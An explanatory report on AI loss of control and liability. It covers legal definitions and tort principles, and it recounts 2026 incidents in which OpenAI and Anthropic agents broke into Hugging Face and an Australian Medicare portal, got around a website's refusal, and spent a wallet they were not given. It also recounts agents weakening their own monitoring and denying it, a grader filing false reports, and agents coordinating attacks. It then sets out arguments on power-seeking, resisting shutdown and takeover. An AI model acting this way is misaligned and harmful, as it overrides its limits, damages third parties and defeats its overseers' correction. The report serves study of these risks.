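# Losing control of AI systems: how likely it is, and who would be liable

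## What loss of control means, and the basic rules of liability

Loss of control is a situation in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early decades of computing. It has drawn much wider attention since companies began to sell AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Some researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten or more, and others at well under one in a hundred.

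A second disagreement is about who should pay when an AI system acts outside the limits people set for it and someone suffers a loss. It could be the developer (the company that trained the model), the deployer (the company or person that put it to work), or the victim, who is often a third party with no contract with either. This question was largely academic until 2026, when companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems.

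### Three meanings of losing control

A control incident is a limited event in which an AI system acts outside the bounds set for it and people then stop it or repair the damage. For example, a coding agent might wipe a company's live database after its user has told it to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, cite a real case of this kind. In this example, the agent does nothing to keep its access, and people cut it off and repair what they can. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was also a control incident.

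In active loss of control, the system itself undermines people's attempts to correct it, and the attempts fail. The most widely used definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report applies the term to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes these scenarios from the misbehaviour of present systems and names three conditions that would allow one to happen: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do harm.

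The tendency could come from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It could also come from a person who designs or instructs a system to escape control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. So an active loss of control could be deliberate, which will matter when a court decides who is to blame.

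Passive loss of control happens when people hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the decisions back, even though the systems do not resist. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate gives several ways this could happen: the systems' decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, people may trust automated answers too much, and competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. For example, if every hospital in a country let software allocate its beds for twenty years, the software would still switch off on command, but nobody would remember how to run the wards without it. Bengio and colleagues leave these cases out of their chapter on loss of control and treat some of them under risks to human autonomy. An estimate of the risk of loss of control that follows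 their chapter therefore leaves out most of what worries people who write about gradual disempowerment.

The wording of the definition also affects which cases count. The 2025 edition of the same review spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this phrase did not settle whether loss of control includes cases where people could recover control, but only at enormous cost. The 2026 wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, bases its classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because a response team can do something only in the first case. The paper notes that even the second case could mean a permanently worse future in which people play a marginal part, rather than extinction.

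Stix and colleagues sort events by how severe they are and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the standard example. The scheme is based on little material. In 130 works, the researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of the economic damage. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction. The researchers left out gradual disempowerment because they found it too uncertain to place on their scale.

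Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that nearly everyone in this debate defines loss of control without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry even after a great harvest. On this definition, control comes in degrees, people can lose it at one level and keep it at another, and one group can have it while another has lost it. The last point is useful for the liability question, because a developer may be able to shut its agent down at any moment while the company whose servers the agent has entered can do very little. But the definition is too broad for the dispute about probability, because by their own account loss of control in this sense has already existed for a long time.

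### How lawmakers word the same idea

California was early to write loss of control into a statute. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The act draws the line at models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident:

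- more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt; or
- property losses above $1 billion.

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaged, with no meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user". A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion.

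The Californian definition is almost the reverse of the one given by Bengio and colleagues, because it sets a threshold of harm but does not require the escape to last. It would cover a model that escaped its developer's control for an hour and destroyed $2 billion of property, but not one that escaped permanently if nobody could expect it to do much damage.

SB 53 has a separate list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The list includes "loss of control" without defining it, and only where it causes death or bodily injury. Theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) also counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The list also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, even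 if the harm is only to property. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's network, hurts nobody and costs the victim a few million dollars can fall outside all of these categories. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that this gap had already arisen in practice, because the act did not cover the hack by OpenAI's system.

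The European Union defines loss of control more broadly. Its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal among the possible causes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four systemic risks that providers who follow the code must always assess. The other three are chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code has a legal use because the European Commission accepts its safety chapter as a way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act.

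The important word in the European code's definition is "reliably". Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system which cheats on a test its user set is already one the user cannot reliably direct, so the definition may cover things that happen now. That seems right as a reading of the words, but the code deals with risks of large-scale harm to the public, and a regulator would probably not treat every chatbot that ignores an instruction as a systemic risk. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 has a broader definition. It includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, which describes most control incidents.

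### The basic rules of liability

SB 53 and the European code cover what developers should assess, publish and report, but not who compensates a victim. That is mostly a matter for tort law, which deals with civil wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other. Judges in the United States and England built much of it case by case, and the details differ between American states.

Negligence is the ordinary rule of liability. A supermarket worker mops an aisle without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. To win damages, the customer must prove that four things are each more likely than not. First, the shop owed the customer a duty of care, as shops do to the people they invite in. Second, the shop breached that duty, because a reasonable shop would have put out a sign. Third, the breach caused the injury. This means both that the customer would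 not have fallen anyway, say from fainting, and that the injury is the kind that makes an unmarked wet floor dangerous. Fourth, the customer suffered damage, here the broken wrist, the medical bills and the lost wages. A customer who skids but grabs a shelf and is unhurt has no claim, however careless the shop was.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if they were careful. If a dog in California bites a passer-by in the street, its owner pays, even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner held it on a short lead. The victim still has to show that the bite happened and what it cost. Common-law courts also apply strict liability to a small class of "abnormally dangerous" activities. Blasting rock with explosives is the usual example, but the test for adding new activities is disputed.

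Product liability holds makers responsible for harm caused by defects in what they sell. If an electric kettle scalds somebody, the defect might be a badly fitted handle on that one kettle (a manufacturing defect), a shape that makes every kettle of the model tip over too easily (a design defect), or the lack of a warning that the lid gets hot (a failure to warn). American courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, so the maker is liable even if it was careful. For design and warnings, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better, for instance by widening the base at little extra cost, which is close to a negligence test.

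Employers are liable for harm their employees wrongfully cause while doing their jobs. If a pizza courier on a delivery drives carelessly and hits a cyclist, the pizzeria must pay, even if it chose and trained the courier well. The cyclist must still prove that the courier was careless, but not that the pizzeria was. The pizzeria would normally owe nothing if the courier had borrowed the van to visit a friend across town, because that trip wasn't part of the job.

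Damages come in two main kinds. Suppose a landlord learns that a flat's boiler leaks carbon monoxide but hides the engineer's report to avoid paying for a repair, and the tenant ends up in hospital. Compensatory damages cover the tenant's losses, including bills, missed wages and pain. Punitive damages are added to punish the landlord and deter others. American courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of a known danger. English courts rarely award them.

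All of this is civil liability, in which the injured person sues and the remedy is usually money. Criminal liability is separate. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the driver may be fined or imprisoned. The pedestrian can also sue the driver under the lower civil standard of proof, and may win even if the prosecution fails. Serious crimes usually also require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness.

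Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the money, so a victim cannot use that provision to recover a loss. The act leaves other legal remedies in place, according to its text in AGORA, so anyone harmed by a frontier model has to rely on the ordinary rules of negligence, strict liability and product liability.

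### How much care is enough

Breach is often the hardest part of a negligence case. Nobody can take every precaution, so a court needs a way to decide which ones a reasonable person would have taken. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand in the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Someone on board could have called for help in time, and the harbour was busy. Hand held that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

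Hand put the reasoning as algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs. Omitting the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

The inequality holds when the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the right-hand side is usually the drop in probability multiplied by the loss.

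Suppose a farmer owns a reservoir above a village. The chance that the dam bursts in any one year is 1 in 10,000, and a burst would do £100 million of damage, so the expected loss is £10,000 a year. An annual inspection costs £4,000. Skipping it is negligent if it would prevent nearly every burst, and still negligent if it would prevent only half, because it would then save an expected £5,000 a year. If the dam were ten times safer to begin with, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of bursting each year, the expected loss would be £1,000 a year and the farmer may reasonably do without the inspection.

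Courts rarely do this calculation with figures. Juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the same considerations: the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the burden of taking precautions. Likelihood here means what a reasonable person could have foreseen beforehand, so the fact that a dam burst does not prove that the risk was high.

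Liability depends in several ways on how likely the harm was. Whether the farmer was negligent depends on P, and foreseeability matters again for causation. The size of a risk bears on whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and a defendant who knew of a serious risk and ignored it may have to pay punitive damages. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Courts can estimate the risk of slips and dog bites from long experience. For a disaster that has never happened, a court would have to rely on experts, and two experts whose estimates of the dam's risk differed by a factor of ten would disagree about whether the farmer should have paid for the inspection.

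## When AI agents acted outside their limits in 2026

The cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 gave courts and forecasters real examples to reason from. In most of them, the developer was also the deployer because its own staff were training or testing the agent. The largest and best documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and both companies published accounts of it.

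### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Before releasing its models, OpenAI tests how well they can hack so that it can decide what safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026 OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model of similar size that it did not intend to release. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Its rules for the test did not allow the agents to access the internet or contact one another.

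Signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a review published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report. On 12 May an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note for other agents in an internal service they shared. Other agents began to leave notes there too, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about the same time, but nobody stopped it.

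OpenAI had another chance to intervene on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed some of the gaps. The leaders of that response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating when OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

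The agents looked for solutions to their tasks on other companies' sites. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, partly with login credentials its users had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored material for the attack in somebody's account at a third company, which OpenAI has not named. Modal confirmed that its platform was intact. OpenAI found no damage at the unnamed company beyond the misuse of the account.

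OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior partly to the test's difficulty. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Many had obtained the right answer days earlier by cheating, but some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

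OpenAI could reconstruct much of this from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. One agent described the attack there as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents went ahead. Another agent held back because its task did not include harming a real company's systems, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board and declined to take part.

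Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff had shut the attacker out, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement, but they did not know whose system it was. They first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Staff instead used a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

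On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own research network and had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines there. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face therefore took nine days from the start of the main intrusion to learn who had attacked it, and it found out because the agents had also attacked their developer, OpenAI.

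OpenAI's own estimates suggest the delay was avoidable. The company already had monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The company made these estimates about its own safeguards with hindsight. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report.

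OpenAI shut down the work it knew of on that family of research models by 23 July, then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. In the August review, it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It had paused one kind of training on its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Responders to the most serious alerts must now pause an agent's work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

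In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack, while OpenAI at first offered only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was conciliatory from the start. On the day OpenAI came forward, he said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He then asked OpenAI to release the agents' records so that researchers could study them, and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. According to the AFP news agency's report in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Delangue said on 31 July that Hugging Face would not take legal action "at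 this time", which leaves a later claim open.

In a 2 August interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), Delangue attributed the incident to engineers' mistakes and compared it to a dishwasher that leaks because somebody used the wrong product. But Delangue said that cyberattacks must stay illegal when agents carry them out, that the companies behind the agents should be accountable, and that disclosure should be mandatory.

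On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the opportunities and risks of increasingly capable AI agents, using the Hugging Face case as its example. Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier, but the government did not learn of the break-in until September.

### The Medicare portal

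On 19 June an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending for an internal task. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

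OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective search through billions of training and test runs. It did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where members of the public report weaknesses in the agency's systems. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

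In the email, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Even so, a message about a vulnerability sent to an inbox for tip-offs looks like routine help from an outside researcher, and this one came from the company whose agent had broken in. Services Australia was slow too, but its delay was a few days, compared with OpenAI's twelve weeks.

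Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and announced a forensic investigation but no lawsuit. The government believed at that stage that the agent had not reached any personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

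### OpenAI's list of cases

By September, journalists were finding more cases of OpenAI agents misbehaving on the internet. The company responded that it was "past time" to set standards for when and how it shares such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. That month it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 17 September 2026).

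By mid-October the list had 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described the four incidents added most recently, all from June. OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September, and it rated two of the four "critical".

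In one of the critical cases, a research agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. The site refused the agent's first request, but the agent got around the refusal. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its chain of thought. The second AI model that OpenAI was using to grade the research did not consistently flag the behaviour. In the other critical case, an agent that was looking up public data ended up changing live systems.

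In a third June case, during a test on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent somebody else's money from it to complete its task. Its chain of thought included a doubt about whether it had permission, then the argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken them. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

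In the October case, one of the AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in a test. OpenAI relies on these graders because people cannot read billions of runs. The company has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and testing, and has extended its monitoring to all tests and to all training of the kind involved.

The list contains only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often models misbehave. OpenAI found many of the cases by searching old records with better tools. The cluster in May and June may mean that the models of those months behaved unusually badly, or that OpenAI searched those months hardest after the Hugging Face intrusion.

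On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign", a result of agents pushing too hard to finish a task, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The report identified no outside victim, but the cases matter for the other incidents because OpenAI's main response to the Hugging Face intrusion was to monitor its agents more closely.

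### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had similar problems. By the end of July it had revealed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing, according to the AFP report that eNCA carried. On 9 October it published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. US government agencies run some of those websites. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

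In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went into the spam pile and nobody acted on it, so the harm was slight. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the case, a delay police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

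### A deletion at an ordinary company

The cases described so far all happened inside companies that develop frontier models. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a business that was using the agent in its own work. An ordinary deployer like PocketOS cannot change how the model behaves, but it does choose what its agent can access. PocketOS was also the first to suffer from the deletion.

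Most businesses probably have more reason to worry about an agent deleting their data than about an intrusion by a swarm of research agents. A company usually notices soon after its database is deleted, so any dispute is more likely to be about who should have prevented the loss. The contract between the deployer and its suppliers may settle part of that dispute, but customers who depended on the data might have no contract with the developer.

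### The cases compared

All of these were control incidents. People stopped the agents each time and kept or recovered control of the systems involved. In the Hugging Face case, agents got back onto the internet after OpenAI had shut them out, which is one feature of active loss of control. But OpenAI eventually stopped them, and having to rebuild systems and delay research is well short of what the definition by Bengio and colleagues requires. None of the cases was a passive loss of control, since nobody depended on the agents too heavily to switch them off.

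The reported damage also falls within "deviation", the mildest category defined by Stix and colleagues. Delangue requested $100 million, which was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, but even that amount is less than a tenth of the category's upper limit.

Regaining control of an agent does not always undo the damage it did. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but its private code had already been seen. The table lists the main cases by date.

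| Case | Severity | Reversibility | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Serious for one business: it lost its database | Only from a surviving copy | The deployer, and any customers who relied on the data |
| Medicare portal, June | Limited on the evidence so far: non-public files, but no known personal data | Staff can repair the portal, but not undo the disclosure | Australian government |
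| Hospital bed data, June | OpenAI rated it critical: 24 years of data | OpenAI can delete its copy | The agency that runs the website |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | One unauthorised payment | OpenAI can repay the money | The wallet's owner |
| Hugging Face, July | The most serious intrusion: 41 servers, credentials and private code | Mostly repaired, but the agents had already copied private data | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and an account holder at another company |
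| False police tip, July | Minor: it went to spam | Fully reversible | Philadelphia police |
| Weakened monitoring, reported in October | No reported harm outside OpenAI | OpenAI can restore the monitoring, but not observe what it missed | OpenAI |

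## The case that loss of control is a serious danger

People stopped the agents in all of the 2026 cases. Researchers who think loss of control is a serious danger doubt that this will continue as AI systems become more capable. Their main argument, which predates the incidents, has five steps. Companies will build capable systems that plan towards goals, because such systems are useful. Training does not reliably determine which goals the systems have. Most goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. A capable enough system could act on that reason. People may then be unable to correct it.

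The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Others accept most of the steps in this argument but think each could easily fail.

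### Useful systems with uncertain goals

A company that wants software to run an engineering project for several months needs a system that anticipates obstacles, changes its plans and keeps going. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that solving problems over such long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever an opponent gets in the way but never stops playing to win. A program can do this without feelings or desires. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that companies have a huge incentive to build software capable of long-term planning, because it needs that ability to replace people in some jobs.

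Companies already sell agents of this kind, so this step is mostly no longer a prediction. The remaining prediction is that AI will outperform people at nearly everything. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, because it has rarely stopped there before. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by itself, surpassed every human player three days after starting from scratch.

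The second step is that developers can measure a modern AI system's behaviour but not the goal behind it. They train the system with a learning algorithm, which adjusts it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. For example, a company might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent could end up pursuing either working software or passed tests. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the agent finds a way to change the tests.

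MIRI compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire for good nutrition. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that someone watching early humans would have seen them eating a fairly healthy diet, though perhaps with a suspicious liking for honeycomb. The mismatch became obvious only when people were clever enough to create more options, such as junk food.

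In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio argues that a very intelligent system can understand what people want without doing it. He also doubts that people can state their wishes precisely enough. Societies face a similar problem when they use laws to tell companies what they may do, because companies keep finding loopholes. Bengio points to fossil fuel companies, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

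The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the underlying idea in general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A system far more intelligent than any person could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not show that training is likely to produce such a system, so the argument also needs the claims about training.

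### Instrumental convergence

Suppose a supermarket gives a very capable agent the goal of keeping its shelves full for a year. If someone switches the agent off in March, the shelves may be empty in April. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because an agent with a different goal might let the shelves run empty. More money and computing power would also help it deal with late deliveries.

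Bostrom's name for this pattern is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom gives five:

- staying in existence;
- keeping the same final goals;
- improving one's own reasoning;
- developing better technology; and
- acquiring resources.

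Even a modest goal might not limit what an agent tries to acquire. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and lost nothing by using the resources.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that an agent may have good reason to change its own goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep a promise. An agent may also gain little from seeking resources if its technology is poor or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. He adds that the thesis doesn't predict which particular actions an agent would take. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and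 questions whether existing accounts can support the argument.

The most worrying consequence is that years of good behaviour by a weak system may be poor evidence of how a stronger one would act. While an agent depends on people, cooperating with them may be the best way to achieve almost any goal, including a bad one. Bostrom warns that an agent cooperating for this reason would stop as soon as it expected to do better without people.

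### From a reason to a loss of control

The fourth step is that a sufficiently capable system could act on a reason to resist shutdown, which would otherwise do no harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most careful version of the whole argument. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts with a comparison that Russell calls the "gorilla problem". People control what happens to the other great apes, arguably because people are more intelligent, and a more intelligent AI system might have the same control over people. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People can also shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution.

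Carlsmith lists ways in which a system might gain power. It could steal or earn money, break into computers to run more copies of itself, pay or deceive people to do physical work, or take over automated factories and weapons. All of these have limits. Success at hacking depends on how good the defences are at the time, and a system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to large organisations with AI of their own. But a system seeking power is harder to deal with than an ordinary industrial accident, such as one that causes radioactive contamination, because the system works against the people trying to contain it.

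The last step is that correction may fail. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems stealing money, and expects people to respond with product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. The 2026 incidents fit this expectation quite well. An agent spent somebody else's cryptocurrency, and OpenAI tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face intrusion. But Carlsmith gives several reasons why such responses might not be enough:

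- AI systems could take over AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than people learn from failures.
- Safer systems may cost more or do less, so careful companies could lose ground to careless ones.
- A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until resistance was likely to succeed.

MIRI is more pessimistic about correcting mistakes. Developers make today's systems reliable by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI argues that many important problems with superhuman systems do not appear in weaker ones, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". A mistake at that point could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

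### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply the six to get the probability that all the premises are true.

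| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
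| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. His two lowest figures are for premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he thought developers could probably remove a lot of power-seeking by penalising it heavily in training, and that ordinary testing would reveal many remaining problems. On premise 5, he saw a very big difference between permanently defeating humanity and causing a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

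The result depends heavily on these two judgments. If both probabilities were 80%, the total would be 21%, and if both were 10%, it would be 0.3%. Two people who agree on the other four premises could therefore differ by a factor of 64. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

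In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the six separate figures. Progress since then has made 65% look low for the first premise. Raising that figure to 95% and keeping the other five gives an overall estimate of 7.5%, so faster progress by itself does not produce a very high estimate.

### Does multiplying the stages distort the answer?

Multiplying six probabilities nearly always gives a fairly low number. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise ends up at only 53% for all six. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses why it might bias his result downwards. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. When judging a later premise, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already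 done a trillion dollars of damage, people's precautions would have failed badly, and the next precaution would look less reliable than it does today.

A catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

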